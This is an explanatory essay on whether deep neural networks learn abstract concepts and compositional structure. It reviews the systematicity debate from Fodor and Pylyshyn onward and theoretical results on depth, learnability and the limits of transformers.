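# Can deep learning form new abstract concepts and compositional structure from low-level features? The evidence

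## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers. Image recognition, machine translation and the language models behind current chatbots all use it. For decades critics have held that such networks learn surface regularities in their data, such as edges, textures and word patterns, without building higher-order concepts or combining concepts by rule. Defenders reply that the many layers exist to build abstract features out of simple ones. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "compositional" has more than one meaning and partly because the critics' claim combines four claims that need different evidence.

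### How a network builds features

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links, and each link carries a number called its weight. A unit multiplies the activity arriving on each link by that link's weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice of function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The units sit in layers, so one line of algebra covers the step from a layer to the next:

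$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ lists the activities in the lower layer, $W$ is the table of weights, $b$ is a list of constants, $f$ is the non-linear function and $h$ lists the activities in the upper layer. The function $f$ matters more than it seems to. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse algebraically into a single one.

Training sets the weights. They start at random values, so the first outputs are guesses. A formula called the loss, $L$, measures how far the outputs lie from the wanted ones. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and each weight then moves a small step downhill:

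$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with $\eta$ as the step size. This is gradient descent, and backpropagation is the algorithm that works out the slopes layer by layer, from the output backwards. After a great many repetitions training stops and the weights stay fixed. The network can then, as Scientific American explains, label images that were not in its training set.

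Nobody specifies what the units in a network's middle layers should respond to. A *feature* is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to. In the standard picture of a vision network, the lowest features are edges, the next layer combines edges into corners and curves, and later layers combine those into wheels or faces. A *representation* is the pattern of activity that encodes something at a given layer. Language models work on the same principle. They turn each word or word fragment into a vector (a list of numbers) and learn to predict the next word or fragment. Nearly all of them use the transformer design, in which each position in a text can draw information from other positions.

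### Concepts and combinations

A *concept* is a representation that picks out a kind of thing, property or relation across varied surface forms and that can be used in further inferences. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) illustrates the role of inference. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" stands for the same relation in both premises. A system with one response to slow animals and an unrelated response to slow cars would have no basis for drawing it.

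*Abstraction* means keeping what different instances share and dropping the details that differ. For example, abstracting from a red square and a red triangle keeps the colour red and drops the shape.

*Compositionality* is the principle that the parts of a whole, and the way they combine, determine its meaning or value. For example, something is a brown cow if it is brown and it is a cow. "Kick the bucket", meaning "die", breaks the principle because its meaning involves neither kicking nor buckets. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two readings of the principle, one about meaning itself and the other about the process by which a speaker works the meaning out. This distinction complicates the study of networks because a network can produce perfectly compositional English through a process that is not compositional.

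*Systematicity* means that the ability to handle one combination brings with it the ability to handle related ones. English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". *Productivity* is the capacity to produce and understand new structures without a fixed limit. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who puts a remark about the rain inside a report of what one person knows, then puts that report inside a report of what another person believes, and so on. Productivity is easier to dispute because no one produces or understands more than a finite number of sentences, so Fodor and Pylyshyn rested their case on systematicity.

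### The argument of 1988

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn were attacking connectionism, the movement that proposed neural networks as models of the human mind. They were writing about how people think, and argued that neural networks failed to explain it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might understand one of these sentences but not the other, because any page can be learned without the rest. People do learn vocabulary this way, since knowing "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer", but no native speaker's command of sentences has such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the point to animals without language. It would be strange to find a creature that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger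 than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. They admit that this is an empirical bet.

The pattern would follow if sentences had parts, "John" and "the girl" were parts of the same type, and a rule allowed either of them on either side of "loves". Anyone who knew the rule could use both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". If each sentence were a single unanalysed item, being able to use one would be no reason to be able to use the other. By the same reasoning, mental representations contain parts, and related thoughts share them.

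Parts make no difference, however, unless mental processes respond to them. So Fodor and Pylyshyn use two properties to define the kind of system they favour, which they call Classical and model on the digital computer. First, complex representations contain simpler ones, and their meaning depends on those parts and how they are arranged. Second, operations apply to representations according to their form. A rule that takes "P and Q" to "P" works whatever P and Q are, so it also takes "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" to "(A or B or C)".

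A network can appear to infer A from "A and B" if exciting a node labeled "A and B" excites another labeled "A". The labels are there for the human reader, and the network would run identically without them. The "A and B" node causes activity in the "A" node but does not contain it. A network of this design could therefore infer A from "A and B" but not from "A and B and C". Fodor and Pylyshyn give a stranger example, a mind that can simplify conjunctions with one, three or five members but not those with two, four or six. They argue that spreading each node over many units does not help, because a pattern can have many physical parts without any of them being meaningful.

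A connectionist could reply by always wiring in both nodes. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this and argued that choosing to build only systematic networks doesn't explain why all minds in nature are systematic. Explaining that requires a mechanism, they argued, and the only known one is Classical. They accept that a network could implement symbol processing, much as transistors implement a program, but then the symbol system explains the thinking and the network is its hardware. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the result as a dilemma. A connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language of thought.

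Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had tried many times to put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which bind a part to its role inside one pattern of activity, became a well-known scheme of this type. Griffiths and colleagues recount that other critics argued people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed in their argument.

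The more serious gap for present purposes is that the argument concerns only what an architecture guarantees. It shows that a network *need not* be systematic, but leaves open whether a network trained on systematic material will become so. Fodor and Pylyshyn regarded network learning as statistical modelling, sensitive to how often things occur together, and doubted that much of thinking consists of this. Their view of learning is a prediction about what training produces, so it can be checked by experiments but not by the argument about nodes and labels.

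### Strange errors and missing algebra

By 2015 networks were good at labelling photographs, but critics could point to two new kinds of error. In the first, networks confidently labelled nonsense images. Slate's *Artificial Intelligence Can't Recognize These Simple Images* (2015) describes how the researcher Jeff Clune and two students used evolutionary algorithms to breed images that networks would mistake for familiar objects. In the second, a change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice turned a correct label into a wrong one. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), notes that findings like the second led people to call the networks' intelligence "alien" and "brittle".

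Ben Goertzel, who works on artificial general intelligence, hypothesised in *Are There Deep Reasons Underlying the Pathologies of Today's Deep Learning Algorithms?* (2015) that both errors come from limits in the representations that networks learn. He thought the same limits would make it hard to combine such networks with the other components of a general AI system. To address this, he proposed developing deep networks whose internal states correspond to an image grammar, which describes a scene as parts in permitted relations. *Symbol Grounding via Chaining of Morphisms* (2017), which Goertzel co-wrote, gives an example of a rule from such a grammar for written characters: a vertical stroke sometimes occurs beside a circle, as in "b" and "d".

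The errors show that the network's categories differ from human ones, but attributing the difference to a lack of grammar is a guess. The reasoning is that a network that recognised a koala as a head with ears attached in the right places would have a basis for rejecting static, which has no ears, while one that only adds up evidence from local textures would not. A network with correct part-whole structure might also make such errors if it misidentified the parts.

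Some of deep learning's founders hold a view quite close to Goertzel's. In *Deep Learning for AI*, the 2021 lecture for their shared Turing Award, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton expect networks that recognise objects through the geometric relations between parts to be far less vulnerable to deliberately misleading images. Goertzel was asking for a different kind of deep network, and he was criticising the popular architectures of 2015 rather than deep networks in general.

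The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a broader criticism in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), where he distinguishes having symbols from processing them algebraically. Symbols are only codes, as when 01000001 stands for the letter A, and Marcus allows that the vectors networks assign to words look remarkably like symbols. He thinks networks lack operations over variables. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, for example, one binds y to 12 and gets x = 14, whether or not 12 resembles any number in earlier exercises. He argues that deep networks are excellent at interpolating between examples they have already seen but frequently do poorly on novel ones, and he recommends hybrids that combine them with symbol-manipulating components. Geoffrey Hinton, who opposes this view, attributes the same position to critics in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*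 (2021). They say that networks cannot deal with compositional hierarchies and that a more symbolic system should do the higher-level reasoning.

Marcus's examples come from systems that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about current ones. His principle has held up better: if a network has an operation over variables, its success should not depend on how closely a new case resembles the training data.

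### What the defenders say

Bengio and colleagues attribute the success of deep networks to "a particular form of compositionality", in which each layer combines the features below it in many ways to make more abstract ones. In their account, concepts are vectors of activity, and tables of weights capture the relations between concepts. Generalisation follows automatically. If Tuesday and Thursday have very similar vectors, they will have very similar effects on all later computation, even though the network has no rule about weekdays.

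This is a good account of abstraction, but it is doubtful that it is also an account of compositionality in Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 sense. A wheel detector helps to activate a car detector, but the car representation need not contain the wheel representation. Much the same is true of the labelled nodes in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. A network could therefore be very good at this layered kind of abstraction and have no systematicity. Bengio and colleagues seem well aware of this gap. They write that the networks of 2021 needed large amounts of data, performed poorly when test cases differed from training cases, and were weak at tasks that require a deliberate sequence of steps. They also want networks to recombine pieces of knowledge as symbolic programs do, but with real-valued vectors throughout. They see the transformer's attention mechanism as a first step, because it selects which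 vectors to combine for each input. The links in Fodor and Pylyshyn's node diagrams could not change with the input in this way.

Buckner's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* connects the dispute to the older one between empiricists, who think knowledge comes from experience, and those who think much of it is inborn. He argues that deep learning's achievements vindicate a moderate empiricism. The classical empiricists said that the mind forms general ideas by leaving out irrelevant detail, but they never explained how. Buckner has proposed that the pooling units in image networks leave out detail in this way. Each unit passes on only the strongest signal from a group of neighbours, which discards the feature's exact location.

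An objection to the empiricist account, which goes back to the philosopher Edmund Husserl, is that things are similar only in some respect. A red triangle resembles a red square in colour and a green triangle in shape. Any system that groups by similarity has to select a respect, and selecting redness seems to mean already having the concept. Training partly answers this objection, since the loss favours some groupings over others and nobody has to specify the respect in words. It doesn't answer the harder part, which is whether a grouping formed this way can then serve as a single, stable unit in inference, as "slower than" has to.

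In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, a reply to Marcus, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun agree with him that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation but deny that engineers must build it in. A hand-coded symbol module works in discrete jumps, so it has no slopes for gradient descent to follow and is hard to combine with the rest of the network. They suggest that people, too, acquired symbols by general learning, as a cultural invention for coordinating joint activities.

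Their most useful remark is that how we interpret errors depends on whether we think symbolic reasoning is all or nothing or comes in degrees. If it is all or nothing, even rare mistakes suggest a fundamental limit. If it comes in degrees, mistakes look like a problem that can be overcome, and what matters is how often they occur and whether they are becoming rarer. But people also fail the all-or-nothing standard because, as Griffiths and colleagues point out, they let what they know about the world distort their judgments of logical validity.

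Griffiths and colleagues would settle the dispute by assigning the two accounts to different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the computational level, which specifies the problem a system solves, from the algorithmic level, which specifies the processes and representations it uses. Under this proposal, logic and grammar describe the problem, and networks describe how minds approximate a solution. Because language models train on data that symbolic systems generated, the rules are part of the problem the models solve, whether or not the models also contain those rules.

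Griffiths and colleagues' proposal resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's offer to treat networks as hardware, but it concedes much less. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that an implementation contains the symbols as physical structures that cause the behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues leave to future research how far this is true of any network, and expect the answer to fall between full implementation and no symbols at all. Their proposal also depends on the factual premise that networks now display compositionality and productivity comparable to people's when both are judged by the same standards. If this premise were false, the division into levels would be of little help.

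### Four claims and what would count against each

Such a premise is harder to judge than it looks, as a toy language devised by the philosopher Gareth Evans shows. Its ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Questions about those hundred sentences can't distinguish the two speakers. According to Russin and colleagues, Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence and checking whether the speaker then understands it with the other predicates. In principle, one could also examine the speaker's internal workings.

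Researchers now do both with networks. A *compositional split* divides the data so that every part appears in training but some combinations appear only in the test. A well-known example uses SCAN, an artificial command language. Even then, a network may pass by using a *shortcut*, a surface cue that gives the right answer without the concept. What a pass or a failure proves depends on which of the following claims is being tested.

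1. *Networks cannot represent compositional structure.* One counterexample refutes this, and it need not involve any training. A proof would do, or a network with weights set by hand, so long as the parts and their arrangement fix the output for every combination. Fodor and Pylyshyn come nearest to this claim, yet they concede that networks can implement symbol systems, so even they do not hold it without qualification. Failures by trained networks, however many, do not support it.

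2. *Networks can represent such structure, but training does not find it.* Goertzel's hypothesis belongs here, and so does most of what Marcus says. The evidence against it would be a network that, after ordinary gradient training, handles combinations it never met, over a wide range of them and with the shortcuts ruled out. The case becomes stronger if changing the network's internal encoding of one part changes the output in just the way the rule predicts. A failure tells against one network, with one body of data and one training method. With language models there is the added problem that their training text is so vast that hardly anyone can say which combinations are new to them, and artificial languages and invented puzzles are ways around it.

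3. *Networks learn concepts already present in human data but originate none.* A concept absent from the training data, which the network forms and uses and which people can afterwards identify, would refute this. The difficulty is in deciding what is new. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate David Hume's account of imagination, which makes new ideas from parts of old ones, with the unicorn, a horse plus a horn. One can argue either way about whether that is a new concept or two old ones. A correct answer to an open problem is not enough by itself, since known ideas may have sufficed to reach it. Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves have no human examples to copy, but then someone has to show that what they learned amounts to concepts.

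4. *Networks form concepts, but need far more data than people do.* Anyone who holds this has given up the first two claims. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions of words and word fragments, at least ten thousand times as much. A network that reached a person's command of a concept from a person's amount of experience would count against the claim. The bookkeeping is open to dispute, however. A trained language model can pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its input, and whether that is fast learning or very slow learning depends on whether one charges it for the trillions of words that came before, and on what one charges a human being for childhood and evolution.

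## What mathematics says networks can represent and learn

A proof about a network with hand-set weights can refute the claim that networks cannot represent compositional structure. Addressing the claim that training does not find such structure requires theorems about where gradient descent leads from random starting weights, which are much harder to prove. Gradient descent will not find some functions that a small deep network can compute exactly, so it is a mistake to cite results about representation as results about learning, as people often do.

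### What depth makes cheap

Consider a function that doubles any number up to one half and folds the remaining numbers back down:

$$t(x) = 1 - |2x - 1| \qquad \text{for } x \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Its graph is a single triangular peak. Applying $t$ to its own output gives two peaks, a third application gives four, and $k$ applications give $2^{k-1}$. Three simple units in two layers compute $t$ once, so $3k$ units in $2k$ layers compute all $k$ applications. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) turned this into a classification problem by placing $2^k$ evenly spaced points along the line and labelling them 0 and 1 alternately. The deep network labels every point correctly.

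A counting argument shows why shallow networks fail. The graph of any network built from these units consists of straight pieces. Adding a graph with $a$ pieces to one with $b$ pieces gives at most $a + b$ pieces, but feeding one into the other can give $a \times b$. The number of pieces can therefore grow much faster with depth than with width. For $k = 43$, a network with 129 units in 86 layers labels almost nine trillion points without an error, while a two-layer network with half a million units in each layer gets at least a sixth of them wrong. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) proved a similar gap between deeper and shallower networks at every depth, and for other kinds of unit, including those in image networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the deep network is compact because it reuses one small module many times.

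The zigzag is one odd function, though, and Telgarsky himself lists as a weakness that his proof covers only a thin family of functions. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, makes a far more general argument. He calls a function of $n$ variables compositionally sparse if a loop-free diagram of small functions computes it and no small function takes more than $k$ inputs, where $k$ stays constant however large $n$ becomes. Finding the largest of a thousand numbers has this flavour, since one can compare the numbers in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on. A deep network wired like the diagram can approximate such a function cheaply. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, the number of weights has to grow as

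$$N_{\text{deep}} \propto \varepsilon^{-k/s}, \qquad N_{\text{shallow}} \propto \varepsilon^{-n/s}$$

where $s$ measures how smooth the functions are. With a thousand variables, an error of 0.1 and $s = 1$, the shallow network needs about $10^{1000}$ weights. If each small function takes two inputs, the deep network needs some multiple of $10^2$.

Poggio then argues that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can be decomposed in this way. A program performs a long series of tiny operations, each on a few bits. These operations can be written out as a circuit of manageable size, which a deep network with sparse connections can copy.

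The two halves of the argument rest on different assumptions. The step from programs to circuits requires polynomial running time and finite-precision answers. The formula for $N_{\text{deep}}$ requires smooth small functions, a fixed number of layers and wiring that matches the diagram. A circuit copied from a program may need more layers for longer inputs, so the formula does not automatically apply to it. Compositional sparsity in Poggio's sense also does not imply systematicity, since even a program that looks up sentences in Fodor and Pylyshyn's enormous phrase book runs in polynomial time. But if an efficient program follows a compositional rule, then for any chosen input length, some network computes the same thing. This should refute the claim that networks cannot represent compositional structure.

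Poggio also argues that because each small function can be learned from a reasonable number of examples, the whole can be learned by training the parts, using data that expose the dependencies among a few variables at a time. He concedes that gradient descent often needs a dense network with far more weights than the finished function requires. A great deal depends on whether the data expose those dependencies, as a very small example shows.

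### A product and a staircase

Let every input be $+1$ or $-1$, decided by a fair coin, and let the target be the product of four of them:

$$y = x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4$$

This is a version of the parity function, because $y$ is $+1$ exactly when an even number of the four inputs are $-1$. It decomposes into steps that each multiply only two numbers, first $x_1$ by $x_2$, then the result by $x_3$, and then that result by $x_4$.

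Now suppose a network computes part of the target $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, say $x_1x_2$. Since $x_1^2 = x_2^2 = 1$, multiplying this guess by the target leaves $x_3x_4$, which averages to zero, so the guess is uncorrelated with the target. The same is true of every smaller product, so a network that has found three of the four relevant inputs predicts no better than one that has found none.

The weights feel this directly. Take a unit that computes $f(w \cdot x)$ with a smooth $f$. Early in training, the slope of the loss for its weight on input $x_j$ is proportional to the average of

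$$y \, x_j \, f'(w \cdot x)$$

where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. While the weights are close to zero, $f'$ is nearly constant, and the expression reduces to the average of $y x_j$, which is zero for every input, relevant or not. Gradient descent has almost nothing to follow.

Adding three simpler terms changes the picture completely:

$$y = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$$

The average of $yx_1$ is now 1, so the weight on $x_1$ starts to grow at once. Once it has grown, $f'$ varies with $x_1$, and the slope for the weight on $x_2$ includes the average of $y x_1 x_2$, which is also 1. That weight then grows, which allows the weight on $x_3$ to grow, and then the weight on $x_4$. The target still contains the hard product, but the easier terms let the network learn it one variable at a time.

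Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, ran this comparison with ten variables hidden among thirty inputs. They trained the same five-layer network, with the same settings, on the ten-step staircase and on the ten-variable product. The network learned the staircase to almost zero error, acquiring the terms from shortest to longest, but made no progress on the product alone. Their proof covers a less ordinary network, which has sparse random links and units that square their inputs, and is trained one layer at a time.

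Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied which targets very wide two-layer networks can learn with ordinary training from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, $d$. Apart from some degenerate cases, such networks can do this exactly when the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one variable that the earlier terms lack. For example, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ meets this condition, but $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ does not, because $x_3x_4$ adds two new variables at once.

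Failing the condition makes learning slower, but not necessarily impossible. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjecture in *SGD learning on neural networks* that training time grows roughly as $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and the leap is the largest number of new variables the learner has to pick up at once. With a thousand inputs, that would be about $10^6$ for the staircase and $10^{12}$ for the product of four. They have proved a version of the conjecture for one class of functions and two-layer networks.

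Ordinary training cannot learn Telgarsky's zigzag, the function that best shows the power of depth, just as it cannot learn the long product. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved that, under some technical conditions, gradient descent on a deep network can learn a function only if some three-layer network already does slightly better than a trivial guess. No three-layer network of reasonable size does so on the zigzag.

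Abbe and colleagues mention an exception to the negative results. Researchers have designed unusual networks whose parts imitate the steps of another learning algorithm, and gradient descent on those networks can learn whatever the imitated algorithm can. The negative results concern networks with a regular design and ordinary starting weights, which are the networks people use.

Training finds the structure of some compositional functions but not others, depending on whether it rewards partial solutions. It can fail to find even a simple rule if the data show only the rule's final answer.

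### Learning synonyms by counting

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Random Hierarchy Model, which works like a small random grammar and is closer to pictures and sentences than products of coin flips are. A class label, such as "portrait", has $m$ alternative expansions, each a string of $s$ high-level features such as a face, a body and a background. Each high-level feature also has $m$ alternative expansions, and so on for $L$ levels. Different expansions of the same feature are synonyms. The rules are random, except that no string can be an expansion of two different features. The network receives only the string of low-level features at the bottom and must predict the class.

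The number of possible inputs is enormous even for small grammars. With $n_c$ classes and inputs of length $d = s^L$, it is

$$P_{\max} = n_c \, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$$

Two-layer networks had to see a sizeable fraction of all these inputs before they learned the task. Networks with more layers than the grammar has levels needed only about

$$P^* \simeq n_c \, m^L$$

In one setting, with eight classes, eight synonyms per feature, strings of length two, and three levels, $P_{\max}$ is about 16.8 million and $P^*$ is 4,096.

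Deep networks achieve this by grouping synonyms, which are different pairs of low-level features that express the same higher-level feature. Replacing each pair with the feature it expresses shrinks an input of eight symbols to four. A second round leaves two, and a third gives the label. The training data doesn't mark which pairs are synonyms, but they can be identified from the labels. If two pairs both express "eye", everything above "eye" in the hierarchy is the same for both, so they have the same class frequencies in a given position. Pairs that express different features usually have different class frequencies because the rules are random.

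Those differences are small, and with few examples chance fluctuations hide them. If each level has $v$ features, the typical relative sizes are

$$\text{signal} \sim \sqrt{\frac{mv}{m^L}}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \sqrt{\frac{n_c m v}{P}}$$

where $P$ is the number of training examples. The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$, which is the number that the experiments gave. For a simplified two-layer network looking at a single patch of the input, Cagnetta and colleagues showed that one step of gradient descent does the counting. The step changes the network's response to each pair according to how often that pair occurs with each class, so with enough data synonyms get the same response.

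They also looked for the grouping in fully trained deep networks by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much the internal activity changed. This change dropped at the same training-set size as the test error did. Swaps at the lowest level stopped affecting the activity from the second layer on, swaps one level up from the third, and so on, so successive layers abstracted away the choice of synonym at successively higher levels.

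In the most informative experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues removed the clue by choosing rules under which every string, at every level, appeared equally often with every class. The grammar was as compositional as before, but deep networks performed close to chance even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. Parity is a special case of this altered grammar. Deep networks also failed on the original grammar under "lazy" training, in which the weights barely change and the network learns no new features.

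In this model, the network starts learning from correlations between low-level patterns and labels, then uses them to build a hierarchy of features that ignores low-level detail. Critics who say that networks rely on surface statistics are thus right about this model, but that reliance does not show that the network fails to learn abstract features.

The model is also relevant to the claim that networks need too much data. A clustering method that compares whole profiles of class frequencies can find the synonyms with only $\sqrt{n_c}\, m^L$ examples, which is a tenth of $n_c\, m^L$ when there are a hundred classes. It is not known whether ordinary end-to-end training can match this. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that between 1,000 and 30,000 examples are needed, comparable with what modern networks require. But they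 had to assume three levels and between five and fifteen synonyms, and with that much freedom in the assumptions, the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

### How a direction becomes independent of context

To count as a concept, a feature should ignore low-level detail and also mean the same thing in different settings, as "slower than" must for both turtles and rabbits. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out exactly how this consistency across settings develops during training in a minimal case with two concepts, shape and colour.

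Subtracting a network's average internal activity for red circles from its average for red squares gives a vector that points from "circle" to "square" among red shapes. The same subtraction for blue shapes gives a second vector. Yang and colleagues define abstraction, $\alpha$, as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so $\alpha = 1$ when they are parallel and $\alpha = 0$ when they are at right angles. This is much narrower than abstraction in general, but a classifier trained to tell squares from circles using only red examples makes fewer mistakes on blue ones when $\alpha$ is higher.

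Code shape as $s = \pm 1$ and colour as $c = \pm 1$. The average activity for any of the four classes is then

$$a + s\,u + c\,v + sc\,q$$

for some vectors $a$, $u$, $v$ and $q$. The red arrow is $2(u+q)$ and the blue arrow is $2(u-q)$. So the trouble comes from $q$, the part tied to the product of shape and colour, which is the smallest case of the products discussed above. The model assumes that the vectors are at right angles to one another, and then

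$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{|q|^2}{|u|^2}$$

The raw inputs have a value $\nu_x$ of this ratio, and the targets that the network learns to produce have a value $\nu_y$. In a network with $L$ hidden layers, the last of them ends up with

$$\nu = \nu_x^{\,1/(L+1)} \; \nu_y^{\,L/(L+1)}$$

For example, let $\nu_x = 1$, so that the arrows in the raw input are at right angles, and $\nu_y = 0.04$. One hidden layer brings $\alpha$ to 0.67 and four bring it to 0.86. Depth helps here only because the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, $\nu_y$ is zero and $\alpha$ reaches 1 at any depth.

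The starting weights affect how $\alpha$ changes over time but not its final value. Usually, $\alpha$ rises above that value and then falls back to it. Smaller starting weights produce a higher peak, and with very small ones $\alpha$ stays close to 1 for so long that it might seem to have settled there.

These results hold for linear networks, which lack the non-linear function $f$ and so can compute only what a single layer could. Their hidden layers therefore cannot build a shape feature out of edges. They can only amplify a shape component already in the input, relative to the product component. The exact solutions explain how training selects a context-independent direction, but not how a network constructs one.

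Yang and colleagues extended part of the theory to infinitely wide two-layer networks with non-linear units. Both kinds of non-linear function they analysed generally weaken the alignment of the arrows and never strengthen it. After training, the linear results hold approximately with an S-shaped function, but with the function that turns negative sums into zero, the inputs matter more and the targets less. In a symmetrical version of the model, perfectly clean labels give $\alpha = 1$ only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1. For much worse inputs, $\alpha$ approaches $-1$, where the direction that means "square" among red things means "circle" among blue ones.

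Small image networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes followed the predictions about depth and starting weights. Yang and colleagues also replaced the non-linear function in one block of the language model Gemma 4 with a linear one. Alignment rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish equivalent, but the accuracy of classifiers on new cases rose by only about one percentage point on average.

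### How far the limits on transformers reach

Suppose a text says in one place that John's mother is Helen and in another that Helen is a doctor. To give the profession of John's mother, a system has to compose two functions, "mother of" and "profession of". In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably if the text lists enough people.

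Their proof replaces the layer with three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has the question about John. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which computes a weighted average over all positions in the text. To reproduce the layer's answer, Faye needs to send Xavier only her share of each average, which consists of $d$ numbers for the weighted sum and one for the total weight. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, that makes $H(d+1)p$ bits. But Faye doesn't know that the question will turn on Helen, so her message has to cover all $n$ people, and a full list of their professions can take $n \log_2 n$ bits. If

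$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

some of the information is lost and the layer must sometimes be wrong.

With 12 heads, 64 dimensions and 16 bits, which are typical of a small model, the message holds 12,480 bits and the theorem applies from about 1,200 people upwards. The minimum error rate it guarantees is close to zero just past that point and never exceeds one third, however long the list. The theorem also covers only one layer, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it breaks down for multiple layers. With two layers, the first can fetch "Helen" and the second can use it to look up "doctor". They also note that the same proof applies to a simple question such as where Einstein was born, if the answer has to appear at the question's last word. The obstacle is therefore how much information can pass through one layer, which would limit a network that had memorised a table as much as one that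 had learned a rule.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the approach to any fixed number of layers. An $L$-layer transformer cannot solve a particular chain of compositions, whose length depends on $L$, whenever

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $n$ is now the length of the text. This is a notable theorem, since it relies on no unproved conjecture. For the small model above with just two layers, however, the condition holds only for texts of more than $10^{1000}$ words. It says nothing about any text that anyone will ever write.

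Peng and colleagues also proved a limit for models with any fixed number of layers, on tasks such as evaluating a long circuit or finding a path through a chain of permitted steps. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about memory in computation, and the limit applies only to problems above some unknown size. They call such results "mere warnings". Written reasoning can also help, because a model can write down an intermediate answer such as "Helen" and then read it again. For long chains of compositions, however, they proved that the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$. Trained language models fail at some two-step questions, but these theorems are too weak to explain failures on short texts.

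### The argument from syllogisms

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, make the bolder claim that learning from examples cannot produce symbolic-level reasoning. They study syllogisms, arguments with two premises and three terms, such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". Of the 256 forms, 24 are valid. They define a system as reasoning at the symbolic level if it recognises every valid form and can construct a counterexample to every invalid one, including on inputs unlike its training data. They do not doubt that networks can represent such reasoning. Their own Sphere Neural Networks, which arrange spheres to stand for the terms, meet the standard without any training data.

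One of their arguments concerns probabilities. From "all A are B" and "all B are C" it follows that all A are C and also, in traditional logic, that some A are C. A language model filling in the blank in "therefore, ___ A are C" has to divide a total probability of one between "all" and "some", so it cannot give both 100 per cent, although both are correct. This argument seems to confuse the probability of writing a word with the probability that a statement follows. A model asked about each conclusion separately can answer "yes" to both with near certainty.

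Another argument is that training a network to go straight from premises to conclusions gives it conflicting goals. Recognising objects requires filling in missing parts, but logical reasoning must not add anything to the premises. Dong and colleagues show this conflict in Euler Net, an image network that reads premises drawn as circles. Given half-circles, it sometimes completed them and reached a conclusion from circles that were not there. When they trained it to reject one type of defective drawing, they could always make another on the new borderline. This is a weakness of Euler Net, but a symbolic program would also need a component to determine whether a half-drawn circle counts as a circle, and that component would have borderline cases too.

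The experiments are more interesting than the impossibility argument. Euler Net had scored 99.8 per cent on test drawings like those it was trained on, but it scored 56 per cent when Dong and colleagues drew circles with random sizes and positions. They then let it generate new training examples from its own errors, and after 19 rounds it reached 97.8 per cent. On a further test that separated the 24 valid forms, it scored 100 per cent on eight of them and 76 per cent overall. The drop to 56 per cent is good evidence that the original training had not produced the general rule. During the later rounds, the network may have been approaching the rule or just covering more of the cases, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

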